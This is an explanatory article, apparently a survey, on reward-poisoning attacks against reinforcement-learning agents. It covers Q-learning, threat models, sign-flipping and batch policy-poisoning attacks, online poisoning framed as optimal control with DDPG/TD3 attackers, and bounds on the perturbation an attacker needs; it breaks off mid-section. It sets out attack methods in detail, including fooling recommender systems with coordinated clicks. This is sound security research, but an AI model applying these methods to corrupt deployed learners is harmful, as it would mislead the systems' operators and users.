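# Finding reward-poisoning attacks on learning agents with deep reinforcement learning

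## Learning from reward, and how an attacker can corrupt it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a number (the reward), and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so the reward is its only evidence of what counts as doing well, and anyone who can change the reward can change what it learns. In reward poisoning, an attacker alters rewards during training so that the agent learns behaviour the attacker chose, or simply behaves badly. Working out which rewards to alter, when and by how much is hard, and one approach is to train a second reinforcement-learning agent to attack the first.

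The agent under attack, which some papers call the victim, is the *learner*. The party that alters its rewards is the *attacker*.

### Q-learning

The usual model of the learner's situation is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s, a, s')$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Future rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward $k$ steps from now has weight $\gamma^k$.

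The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted reward that the learner can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. For the best possible policy these values, written $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman equation

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

A learner that knew $Q^*$ could act optimally by taking the action with the largest value in every state. Q-learning estimates these values from experience. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after every step it changes the entry for the pair it has just tried:

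$$Q_{t+1}(s_t,a_t) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_t(s_{t+1},a')\right).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves toward the new estimate in the bracket, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action rated highest in the next state. That discounted value is calculated from the table itself, so an error in one entry can spread to neighbouring entries.

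A learner that always takes the action with the highest entry might never retry one that looked poor early on. Learners commonly avoid this with ε-greedy exploration. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the learner takes the action with the highest entry, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random.

### A poisoned update in numbers

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) place the attacker between the environment and the learner. At each step, the environment produces a reward $r_t$, the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_t$, and the learner updates as usual using $r_t + \delta_t$. The attacker does not alter the states or transitions. The only restriction is that $|\delta_t|$ cannot exceed a fixed bound $\Delta$.

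The running example is a row of five cells. The learner can step left or right, and if it steps into a wall it stays where it is. Each move earns −0.1, and the rightmost cell is a goal worth 1. Without an attack, the learner learns to walk right. The attacker wants it to walk right everywhere except in the leftmost cell, where it should go left and keep hitting the wall.

In their experiments every table entry starts at 0, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.9, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Suppose the learner is in the leftmost cell and happens to step left. Without an attack the entry for "left" becomes

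$$0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times (-0.1 + 0.9 \times 0) = -0.09,$$

which is worse than the untouched 0 for "right", so the learner will now favour going right. If the attacker adds $\delta = 0.5$, the same update gives

$$0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times (-0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0) = 0.36.$$

"Left" now looks better, so on its next visit the learner will choose it with probability 0.95 (0.9 from the greedy choice, plus half of the 0.1 probability of a random choice).

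Two complications arise even in this small example. First, if the attacker stops there and the learner keeps bumping into the wall, the entry decays to 0.24, 0.13, 0.02 and then −0.07, so the preference flips back after four clean updates. Second, the false value spreads to the second cell. A learner that steps left from there lands in a cell with an apparent value of 0.36, so its entry for that move becomes $0.9 \times (-0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.36) \approx 0.20$. The learner would then favour "left" in the second cell too, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants there. Because each perturbation affects later ones, researchers treat choosing perturbations as a sequential decision problem, the attack MDP, whose state includes the learner's table.

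### Who could be in a position to do this

In many applications the reward comes from outsiders. Zhang and colleagues cite recommender systems, where the reward is often a user's click, purchase or time spent on an item, and conversational systems that learn from the sentiment of users' replies. A group of accounts can shift what such a recommender learns without breaking into it, by clicking on one kind of item and ignoring another.

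This group is much weaker than the attacker in the formal model, though. It affects only the rewards from its own sessions, it would not normally see the recommender's internal values, and it has little room to adjust the size of a perturbation because a click either happens or doesn't. Zhang and colleagues also cite Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release. Tay is decent evidence that people will try to corrupt a system that learns from them, but it is a less direct example of reward poisoning because the users supplied remarks, not numbers added to a reward.

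### Threat models

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker can see and what it is allowed to change. Papers on reward poisoning differ on all three, so readers need to know the threat model to interpret an attack's success rate.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies as targets of attack. When an attack happens matters as much as what it targets. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) calls an attack training-time if the attacker can modify what the agent learns, and test-time if the attacker can act only against an agent that has finished training. A typical test-time attack changes a few pixels in a video-game frame so that a fixed policy picks the wrong action. The policy itself doesn't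 change, so the agent behaves normally again once the pixels are restored. Reward poisoning is a training-time attack, because a policy that has stopped learning no longer uses its reward. It alters what the agent learns, so its effects last after the attacker has gone, at least until enough clean experience reverses them.

Attacks during training can take place in a batch or an online setting. In the batch setting, the rewards are in an existing dataset, and the attacker can study and edit all of it at once. In the online setting, the attacker must choose each perturbation as the step happens, without knowing what comes next. Zhang and colleagues consider the batch problem easier and study the online one.

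A targeted attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy $\pi^\dagger$, which assigns to each state the set of actions the attacker would accept there. If that set contains every action, the attacker doesn't care what the learner does in that state. The remaining states are the target states, and in many applications they are a small fraction of the total. An untargeted attacker only wants the learner to do badly, which is a much looser goal because there are usually many ways to do badly.

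For the targeted case, Zhang and colleagues measure success by the attack cost $J$, the expected number of steps on which the learner does not yet hold the target policy. A lower $J$ is better for the attacker. An attack is *feasible* if its $J$ is finite over an unlimited run, and whether a feasible attack exists depends on the size of $\Delta$. $J$ does not measure how much the attacker changes the rewards, so an attack that changes every reward by the full $\Delta$ can still have a very low $J$.

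A white-box attacker knows the environment and the learner's algorithm and internal state. In Zhang and colleagues' model, it sees the whole Q-table at every step, along with the state, action, next state and reward, and the only thing it doesn't know is how future random events will turn out. A black-box attacker must rely on what it can observe from outside. Demontis and colleagues add a grey-box category for partial knowledge, for example an attacker that sees states and rewards but not the details of the algorithm. They call the white-box setting unrealistic in practice but useful as a worst case. Attackers with less knowledge often train a surrogate, a stand-in for the learner, and design the attack against that.

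**Budget.** Zhang and colleagues limit only the size of each perturbation, using the bound $\Delta$. Other natural limits are the sum of all perturbations over a run and the share of steps on which the attacker may intervene. A limit on the share of steps is closer to the situation of the clicking accounts. Demontis and colleagues describe an attack of roughly this sort, in which the attacker knows nothing about the learned policy and occasionally flips the sign of the reward when the environment reaches a chosen state. These budgets are not interchangeable, because an attack with small changes per step may have a large total, and one that alters very few steps may need a large change on each.

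**Adaptivity.** In a non-adaptive attack, $\delta_t$ depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so the learner in effect learns from a different but fixed reward function. In an adaptive attack, $\delta_t$ also depends on what the learner has learned so far. In the five-cell example, an adaptive attacker could make a large change to the reward on the first visit to the leftmost cell and only small changes afterwards, while a non-adaptive attacker would have to make the same change every time the learner made the same move. An adaptive attack requires some knowledge of the learner's internal state, so it tends to be white-box.

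### Actor-critic learning for continuous actions

An attacker that learns its own rule by reinforcement learning has to choose a real number between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ at every step. Q-learning is awkward here because both the update and the greedy choice need the action with the highest value, which is easy to find in a row of a table but not in a continuous range. Deep Q-networks (DQN), which replace the table with a neural network, have the same problem because they have one output unit for each possible action, as *Reward Machines* (2020) explains, and the attacker has infinitely many possible actions.

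Actor-critic methods avoid this problem by using two networks. The actor $\mu(s)$ takes in a state and outputs an action directly. The critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates how good an action is in a state. The critic learns from rewards, and the actor learns from the critic's estimates.

Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, introduced the version known as Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, or DDPG. The agent acts by taking the actor's output and adding random noise, which is its only means of exploration. It stores each transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so that one experience can serve many updates. For each sampled transition it computes

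$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \mu'(s'))$$

and moves the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$ by reducing the squared difference. It then adjusts the actor's weights in whatever direction makes $Q(s, \mu(s))$ larger. For this it asks how the critic's value would change with a slightly different action, and how the actor's weights would have to change to produce that action.

The primes mark "target networks", which are slowly moving copies of the actor and the critic (unrelated to the attacker's target policy). After each update, the copies take a small step towards the current networks, $\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\theta'$, with $\tau$ much smaller than 1. Without these copies, the value the critic is trained to predict would shift every time the critic learned, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning then went very badly in many environments.

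DDPG has a weakness that its design makes worse. The critic's estimates contain errors, some too high and some too low, and the actor goes looking for actions that the critic rates highly. It therefore tends to find the errors on the high side. These feed into $y$, and the overestimates grow. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, measured this effect in DDPG and proposed Twin Delayed DDPG, or TD3, which makes three changes:

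- It trains two critics and uses the smaller of their two estimates when it computes $y$. This may make values too low, but the actor avoids actions with low values, so such errors spread less.
- It updates the actor and the target networks less often than the critics (once for every two critic updates in their experiments), so that the actor follows estimates that have had time to settle.
- It adds a little clipped random noise to the next action inside $y$. The critic then learns similar values for similar actions, and the actor has fewer narrow, spurious peaks to exploit.

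On Ant, a simulated walking task, TD3 reached an average return of 4,372, against 1,005 for a standard implementation of DDPG and 889 for a version that Fujimoto and colleagues had retuned. On another task, HalfCheetah, TD3 scored 9,637, the retuned DDPG 8,577 and the standard implementation 3,306, so most of TD3's gain over the standard implementation came from tuning rather than from its three changes. On Ant, where retuning didn't help, the pair of critics seems to matter most. Removing it lowered the return from 4,185 to 850, while removing either of the other two changes lowered it far less.

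Zhang and colleagues chose TD3 for their attacker, which suits the problem because the attacker's action is a single bounded number. An actor whose last unit is a tanh function, as in the DDPG implementation of Fujimoto and colleagues, outputs a value between −1 and 1. Multiplying this value by $\Delta$ gives a perturbation that is always within the bound.

The attacker could also have chosen perturbations from a grid. Because the action is a single number, a grid would largely avoid the usual problem that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions (Lillicrap and colleagues count 2,187 for a seven-jointed arm with three settings per joint). But a coarse grid is less precise. In the five-cell example, with all other entries still at 0, any first perturbation above 0.1 makes "left" the preferred action in the leftmost cell, but one above roughly 0.22 also makes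 "left" look attractive in the second cell. An attacker restricted to steps of 0.25 could not choose a value between these two thresholds.

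## Poisoning recast as a control problem, 2018 to 2019

In the first reward attacks on reinforcement learners, researchers wrote a rule for changing rewards, or solved once for the best set of changes, rather than training an attacker. An attacker first learned its own rule by deep reinforcement learning in 2019, but the learners it attacked did not use reinforcement learning.

### Rules written by hand

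In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to defend an emulated network of 32 computers. An intruder spreads from three compromised machines towards a critical server. The agent can isolate and patch a machine, reconnect it, move the server, or do nothing. The agent, a variant of DQN, trains on batches of stored experiences to reduce a loss, the squared gap between its current estimate of an action's value and a new estimate based on the reward. For each batch, the attacker calculates how steeply the loss changes with each reward and flips the sign of the reward with the steepest slope, provided the flip increases the loss. Han and colleagues let the attacker tamper with at most 5% of all experiences.

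The loss went up as intended, but the agent still learned the best actions. The attack only delayed it, although Han and colleagues note that the delay can be significant. The result isn't very surprising, because the loss can grow without changing which action the agent prefers. The slope of the squared gap with respect to the reward is twice the gap, so the rule selects the experiences about which the learner is already most mistaken, whether or not they affect that preference. The 5% cap probably also limits the attack. If the flips were spread evenly across all experiences, every average reward would shrink to 90% of its true value, and the best policy would stay the same.

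The same attacker did far more damage by misreporting the condition of two machines at a time. The number of machines the agent saved fell from 21 to 3.3, and a second type of agent saved 4.9 instead of 20. But in that experiment the attacker could falsify every experience, so the comparison doesn't show that rewards are a weaker target than states.

An attacker with access to a stored data set can aim at the final policy directly. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, consider a learner that estimates the transition probabilities by counting, averages the recorded rewards for each pair of state and action, and then computes the best policy for the resulting MDP. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the recorded rewards $r^0$ that makes the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ the best one by some margin $m$:

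$$\min_{r}\ \lVert r - r^0\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + m \ \text{ for every } s \text{ and every } a \neq \pi^\dagger(s).$$

Ma and colleagues replace the maximum in the Bellman equation, which would normally make such a problem hard to solve, with the value of the target action. They can do this because the constraint already guarantees that the target action has the highest value. All the constraints then become linear and the problem is convex, so standard software finds the global optimum. A solution always exists. For instance, the attacker can give every target action the value $m$ and every other action the value 0. Working backwards through the Bellman equation then gives rewards of $(1-\gamma)m$ for target actions and $-\gamma m$ for the others.

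The smallest example from Ma and colleagues has two states and two actions, "stay" with reward 1 and "move" with reward 0, and the attacker wants the learner always to move. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a margin of 1, the optimal attack swaps the two rewards in both states. Larger examples needed proportionally much smaller changes. In a vehicle simulation with 400 recorded steps, the attack redirected the vehicle to a new destination by changing the rewards by a Euclidean length of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. When they instead minimised the sum of the absolute changes, the attack changed only 10 of the 400 rewards.

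In a grid world, an attacker could redirect the learner by altering a single reward. The original best route was a long one that avoided penalty cells, and the attacker wanted the learner to take a shortcut through two of them, each with a penalty of 10. The optimal sparse attack left the rewards along the route unchanged and added 3.27 to the reward for one action at the goal, where the learner stays forever once it arrives. The learner then received that reward at every step it spent at the goal, so it took the shortcut to get there sooner.

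Ma and colleagues prove that, in the batch setting, there is always an optimal attack that shifts every reward for a given state and action by the same amount. This makes sense because the learner uses only the average of those rewards, so their order doesn't matter and an attacker gains nothing from timing.

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, apply a similar analysis to Q-learning, where the learner minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. They focus on attacks where the false cost is always the same for a given state and action. They call these attacks "stealthy" because this consistency makes them hard to detect. Such attacks are non-adaptive in the terms used earlier. If the learning rate shrinks in the usual way, the learner's table converges to the correct values for the false costs.

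Huang and Zhu prove that falsifying the costs changes no entry in the learner's table by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change in the costs. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an attacker who changes each cost by at most 0.1 can shift each entry by at most 1. So if some entry must move by at least $D$ before the learner prefers the target policy, any attack whose largest cost change is less than $(1-\gamma)D$ fails.

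They also give an exact condition for success. Let $\tilde V(s)$ be the long-run discounted false cost of following the target policy from state $s$. The learner ends up with the target policy if and only if, for every state and every other action,

$$\tilde c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde V(s') > \tilde V(s).$$

In words, departing from the target policy once and then returning to it must lead to a higher cost than never departing. Ma and colleagues use the same constraint, but with rewards instead of costs and with a margin.

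An attacker that can falsify costs in only some states may still control the learner's behaviour in the others, because actions elsewhere lead to the states where it can. In the five-cell example, an attacker with access to only the leftmost cell could make the learner walk left from anywhere by rewarding it enough for repeatedly hitting the wall there. It could not make the learner move back and forth between the second and third cells, because that route never reaches the leftmost cell and the goal still gives a higher reward. Huang and Zhu give a test, based on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, for whether access to a given set of states is enough to force a target policy whatever the true costs are. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021), a survey, summarises this result as showing that a small subset of states can be enough, which is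 true in some cases but not all.

Ma and colleagues and Huang and Zhu calculate what the learner will eventually learn, but ignore how its estimates change along the way. The sign-flipping attacker uses the learner's current estimates, but only to increase the loss on the next update. To get quick results against an online learner, an attacker needs to consider both the learner's current estimates and the effect of each change many updates later, which none of these attacks does.

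### Putting the learner into the attacker's state

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, combined the two by treating the attack as an optimal control problem. Control theory deals with steering a system that changes over time, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, at the lowest total cost. Here the system is the learner. Their learners receive no rewards and choose no actions. At each step the environment draws a data point $z_t$ from a fixed distribution $P$, and the learner updates its model parameters $\theta_t$ by some rule $f$. The attacker sees $z_t$ first and replaces it with a point $\tilde z_t$ of its choice, so the update becomes

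$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, \tilde z_t).$$

At every step the attacker pays a running cost with two parts:

$$g_t = \lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, \tilde z_t).$$

The first part (the "nefarious" cost) measures how far the learner is from what the attacker wants, for example the distance between $\theta_t$ and a target model. The second part penalizes the perturbation and grows as $\tilde z_t$ moves away from $z_t$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much perturbation the attacker will accept to bring the learner a given amount closer to the attacker's goal. With a different first part, the same formula covers an attacker that wants to drive the learner away from a good model or make it misbehave on a few special inputs.

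The attacker's own decision problem is then an MDP:

- The state is the pair $(\theta_t, z_t)$, the learner's current model and the incoming data point.
- The action is the replacement point $\tilde z_t$.
- The next state consists of $f(\theta_t, \tilde z_t)$, which follows exactly from the action, and a new data point drawn from $P$.
- The objective is to minimise the expected sum of the running costs, discounted by $\gamma$ per step.

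Including $\theta_t$ in the state is important because it gives the attacker's problem the Markov property. Past perturbations can affect the future only through the current model, so an attacker that sees $\theta_t$ needs no record of what it did before. It can therefore use any method that solves MDPs, including deep reinforcement learning. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues turned to Q-learning in 2020, they replaced $\theta_t$ in the state with the learner's Q-table. That problem is harder in one respect. The data points in the 2019 model arrive no matter what the learner does, whereas a Q-learner's actions determine which states it visits next, so a poisoned reward also changes the data that follows.

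### Two ways to solve it

The attacker doesn't know $P$, so it can't calculate the expected future cost exactly. It estimates $P$ from the data points it has already seen, and Zhang, Zhu and Lessard propose two ways to use that estimate.

The first approach, model predictive control, is to replan at every step. The attacker samples one sequence of $h$ future data points from its estimate, and a nonlinear programming solver searches for the $h$ replacements that minimise the total cost over that sequence. The attacker applies the first replacement, discards the rest, observes the next real data point and plans again. The solver needs the formula for the learner's update rule, and the attacker has to run the solver once for every data point.

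The second is to train a DDPG agent before the attack begins, on a simulation built from the estimate. The resulting policy takes in the learner's model and the incoming data point and outputs a replacement, and the attacker uses it for the entire attack without retraining. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard point out that DDPG doesn't need the formula for the update rule and so suits a black-box attack. This is a fairly loose use of "black-box", because the policy needs the learner's parameters as input at every step and the attacker needs something that behaves like the learner to train the policy against.

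Their first test was a small one, on a learner that runs a soft version of k-means clustering. Each new data point pulls all the cluster centres slightly towards it, the nearest most strongly. The data come in equal parts from two bell curves centred at −1 and +1. The centres start at −2 and +2 and would normally drift inwards to −1 and +1, but the attacker wants them to move outwards to −3 and +3. The table below gives the discounted costs over 500 steps, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a planning horizon of 100 steps. The last column, calculated from these costs, gives each attacker's cost reduction as a share of that achieved by an idealised attacker that knows all future data.

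| Attacker | Discounted cost | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3643 | 0% |
| Greedy | 3372 | 11% |
| Planning at every step | 1265 | 99.6% |
| DDPG, trained once | 1267 | 99.5% |
| Future known | 1256 | 100% |

The greedy attacker minimises only the running cost of the current step. In this test, it missed most of the possible gain because it ignored future steps. The two far-sighted attackers came within 1% of the attacker that knew the future data, so not knowing that data made little difference here.

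### Why good attacks pay early

The greedy attacker shifted each data point only slightly, and the centres stayed close to where they would have been without the attack. The planning and DDPG attackers made large perturbations in the early rounds, at a high immediate cost, and quickly drove the centres towards the targets. After that, smaller perturbations were enough to hold the centres there.

A rough calculation shows the source of the difference. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, $\lambda$ is 10, and each data point moves only its nearest centre. If a centre is one unit from its target, the shift that minimises the current step's cost is about $10 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 0.1$. Clean data keep pulling the centre back towards −1, so shifts this small leave it at about −1.2, far from −3.

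A displaced centre, however, loses only about 1% of its displacement per step. The attacker discounts the future by another 1% per step, so the benefit of one displacement adds up to about $1/(1-0.99^2) \approx 50$ times its value in the first step. An attacker that counts the full benefit will accept shifts fifty times larger for the same distance to the target. By the same arithmetic, it holds the centre at about −2.7. It also has reason to make large shifts early, because each step that the centre spends far from its target is penalised heavily and the first steps are discounted least.

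### Ten tests on real data

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard then ran five tests on soft k-means and five on online logistic regression, a classifier that adjusts its weights after each labelled example. The data included banknote measurements, medical records, sonar readings and images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. In the logistic regression tests, the attacker could change an example's features but not its label. The learner's starting model and the attacker's target were random, and each attack lasted 300 steps.

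Training DDPG took 24 hours on a 12-core processor. For a fair comparison, the planning attacker had the same 1,000 data points from before the attack and a total running time of at most 24 hours. Within that limit, it could look 80 steps ahead in seven tests but only 20 in the other three, which all used logistic regression on data with many features.

With a horizon of 80, planning matched the attacker that knew the future in all seven tests, and DDPG did nearly as well in most of them. In the three tests with the shorter horizon, DDPG did better than planning. The greedy attacker did barely better than no attack in all ten tests.

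In most of the logistic regression tests, the far-sighted attacks clearly made an early sacrifice for a later gain. Their cumulative cost rose above the cost of doing nothing for roughly the first 50 steps, then fell much faster. With a horizon of 20, the planner only partly found this strategy, because much of the benefit of an early sacrifice came beyond that horizon.

DDPG's advantage in those three tests came from the limit on computing time, and given enough time planning was at least as good. The limit is realistic, though, because a planner has to compute while the attack is under way, and 24 hours spread over 300 steps already allows nearly five minutes per data point. DDPG trains beforehand and then needs only one pass through a small network per step. But its policy fits only one learner, one target and one data distribution, so a new target would presumably require another 24 hours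 of training. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard also tested only small problems. They compressed all data to at most 30 features, and the attacker's state, which combines the learner's model and the data point, contained at most about 90 numbers.

### What ignorance of the data can cost

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard also prove a limit on how much the attacker loses by working from an estimate $\hat P$ in place of the true distribution $P$. Suppose the two differ by at most $e$, where $e$ is the sum over all data points of the absolute difference in probability, and no running cost exceeds $C_{\max}$. Then the best policy for the estimated problem, used in the real one, costs at most

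$$\frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}\, e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

more than the truly best policy. The proof first shows that the estimated cost of any fixed policy is wrong by at most half this amount. It then applies that fact twice, once to the policy the attacker picks and once to the policy it should have picked. If the data come from a finite set of $N$ points and the attacker has seen $n$ samples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

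$$e \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left((N+1)\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)},$$

so the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The bound on the loss shrinks at a reassuring rate for an attacker as data is added, but it is too loose to be useful at the sample size used in the experiments. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total discounted cost of any policy is at most $100\,C_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if $e$ is below about 0.01. With the experiments' 1,000 samples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is nearly $1{,}000\,C_{\max}$, ten times the worst possible loss, even for a data set with just two distinct points. It also holds only if the attacker finds the best policy for the estimated problem, which DDPG doesn't guarantee. The evidence that these attacks are close to optimal therefore comes from the experiments, and the theorem mainly shows that more data will eventually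 help.

### Greedy attacks reconsidered

Four years later, *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about greedy attacks. In its setup, a "student" model learns from labels supplied by a "teacher", and an attacker changes the labels before they reach the student. The attacker picks a number $a$ and replaces the true label $y$ with $y(1-a) + y^* a$, where $y^*$ is the label it wants the student to predict. It incurs a penalty proportional to $a^2$.

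Margiotta and colleagues compared four attackers: one that always uses the same $a$, a greedy one, one trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm TD3, and one that knows all future data. For linear regression and for a simple one-layer classifier, the greedy attacker's long-run cost was only slightly above that of the attacker that knew the future. The TD3 attacker came third, behind the greedy one, although it needed longer data streams and much more computing.

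The two papers define "greedy" differently, though. A perturbation at step $t$ changes the learner's model only from step $t+1$. In Zhang, Zhu and Lessard's general and logistic regression formulas, the running cost uses the model before the update, so an attacker that minimises only the current step's cost has no reason to perturb anything. This made their greedy baseline very weak almost by definition. Their k-means formula uses the updated model, which is why the greedy attacker achieves a little there.

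Margiotta and colleagues note the delay and have their greedy attacker also count the cost at the next step. They multiply that cost by a weight to account for all the later steps the attacker doesn't consider, and tune the weight by simulating the learner over a long run. In the linear case, they derive the right weight, which equals the number of steps a disturbance to the learner's parameters takes to fade. With their settings it is 50, the same as the factor in the k-means calculation above.

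Together, the results suggest that an attacker must value the lasting effect of a perturbation but may not need to plan a sequence of perturbations or train a network to do so. It is less clear how far this carries over. Margiotta and colleagues measured costs after the student had settled into a steady state, and they say that their analysis doesn't cover the transition, which is when Zhang, Zhu and Lessard observed the early sacrifice. A single weight on the next step would also be a crude guide for attacking a Q-learner, because the value of a perturbation then also depends on where the learner goes next.

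They also show that an attack can move a learner further when the learner updates after every example, as Q-learning does. If the penalty on perturbation is set so that an optimal attack on very large batches pulls the student halfway from the teacher to the target, the greedy attack pulls it three quarters of the way when labels arrive one at a time. This is because the attacker can fit each change to one example, whereas a single $a$ for a whole batch has to suit all its examples on average.

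Margiotta and colleagues also found that the learner's whole model can be too large a state for a TD3 attacker to handle. When the learner was a two-layer neural network with 1,100 weights, they let the attacker see only the 100 weights of the output layer.

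## How large a perturbation must be, and why adaptive attacks are faster

Knowing what any attacker could achieve against a learner helps in judging a trained attacker. For Q-learning, Zhang and colleagues (2020) derived two thresholds on the bound $\Delta$. Below the lower one, every attack fails, and above the higher one, a non-adaptive attack that they designed by hand succeeds. They also designed an adaptive attack, which takes the learner's Q-table into account. It needs larger perturbations, but in the five-cell example it took about 30 steps, compared with more than 9,000 for the non-adaptive attack.

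### How far an attacker can move the Q-table

Huang and Zhu proved their limit on changes to the Q-table only for false costs that never vary. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for every attack, adaptive ones included. From some step onwards, with probability 1,

$$\big|Q_t(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)\big| \le \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

The usual convergence proof for Q-learning assumes a fixed reward function, so it doesn't cover an adaptive attacker, who may give the same move a different reward each time. The Q-table may then never settle. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the learner with two imaginary ones that start from the same table and go through the same states and actions. One always receives $r_t + \Delta$ and the other $r_t - \Delta$.

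In the Q-learning update, raising the reward or any entry in the old table never lowers the new entry. So if the "plus" learner's entries are at least as high as the real learner's at one step, they are also at least as high at the next. The tables start out equal, so by induction the real table always lies between the two imaginary ones.

The imaginary learners have fixed reward functions, so the standard proof applies to them. It requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state and the learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace ($\sum \alpha_t = \infty$ and $\sum \alpha_t^2 < \infty$). Adding $\Delta$ to the reward at every step raises every value by $\Delta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the upper limit, and subtracting $\Delta$ gives the lower limit.

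Zhang and colleagues' experiments violate one of these assumptions because they use a constant learning rate of 0.9. This matters little on the chain, where moves and rewards are deterministic and Q-learning also converges with a constant learning rate. In a noisy environment, the learner's Q-values would keep fluctuating at that rate, and the guarantee would not apply.

### When every attack fails

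To make the learner prefer some other action to the best one, the attacker has to close the gap between their values. It can raise one entry by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ and lower the other by the same amount, so it can close a gap of at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Two thresholds follow:

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\Big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - \max_{a\neq\pi^*(s)}Q^*(s,a)\Big],$$

$$\Delta_2 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\max_s\Big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - \max_{a\in\pi^\dagger(s)}Q^*(s,a)\Big].$$

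Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. $\Delta_1$ depends on the smallest gap across all states. If $\Delta$ is below $\Delta_1$, the attacker cannot permanently change the learner's choice in any state, so the learner ends up with the optimal policy. $\Delta_2$ depends on the largest gap that the attacker has to close to install its target policy. If $\Delta$ lies between $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the attacker may be able to spoil the learner's policy in some states but cannot make the learner keep the target policy.

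In the five-cell chain, the move into the goal gives a reward of $-0.1 + 1 = 0.9$ and ends the episode. We get the other values by working backwards with $\gamma = 0.9$. For example, going right from the third cell has a value of $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.71$.

| Cell | Value of going right | Value of going left | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (next to the goal) | 0.900 | 0.539 | 0.361 |
| Third | 0.710 | 0.385 | 0.325 |
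| Second | 0.539 | 0.247 | 0.292 |
| Leftmost | 0.385 | 0.247 | 0.1385 |

The gap is smallest in the leftmost cell because a step left there wastes only one move, whereas elsewhere the learner also has to walk back. The leftmost cell is also the only one where the attacker's target action differs from the optimal action. Both thresholds therefore equal $0.1 \times 0.1385 / 2 = 0.0069$, the figure Zhang and colleagues report.

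Based on this result, they suggest defending the learner by designing rewards so that the best action in each state is far better than the others. This helps only if the attacker's $\Delta$ stays fixed. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every gap by ten, but if the attacker's perturbations grow in proportion, as they would if the attacker can fake whatever feedback real users give, the learner is no safer.

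The figure of 0.0069 is a safe limit, but a very cautious one. On the chain, a direct calculation gives the exact threshold. For the target policy to last, bumping into the wall for ever must look better than walking to the goal. Each bump earns at most $-0.1 + \Delta$, so an endless series of them is worth at most

$$\frac{-0.1 + \Delta}{1 - 0.9} = -1 + 10\Delta.$$

The walk to the goal takes four moves. Even if the attacker subtracts $\Delta$ from the reward for each move, the walk is still worth $0.385 - 3.44\Delta$. Bumping is worth more only if $\Delta$ exceeds about 0.103, which is 15 times the certified limit.

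On this chain, knowing the learner's table can make an attack faster, but an adaptive attacker still needs a $\Delta$ of at least 0.103. As long as the target policy holds, "left" has the highest entry in the leftmost cell, so every bump pulls that entry towards at most $-1 + 10\Delta$, whatever the attacker knows about the table. The comparison with the imaginary "minus" learner shows that the entry for "right" can't stay below $0.385 - 3.44\Delta$.

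### A fixed attack that works

For larger $\Delta$, Zhang and colleagues construct a non-adaptive attack and prove that it succeeds. The attacker calculates it once, before the learner starts:

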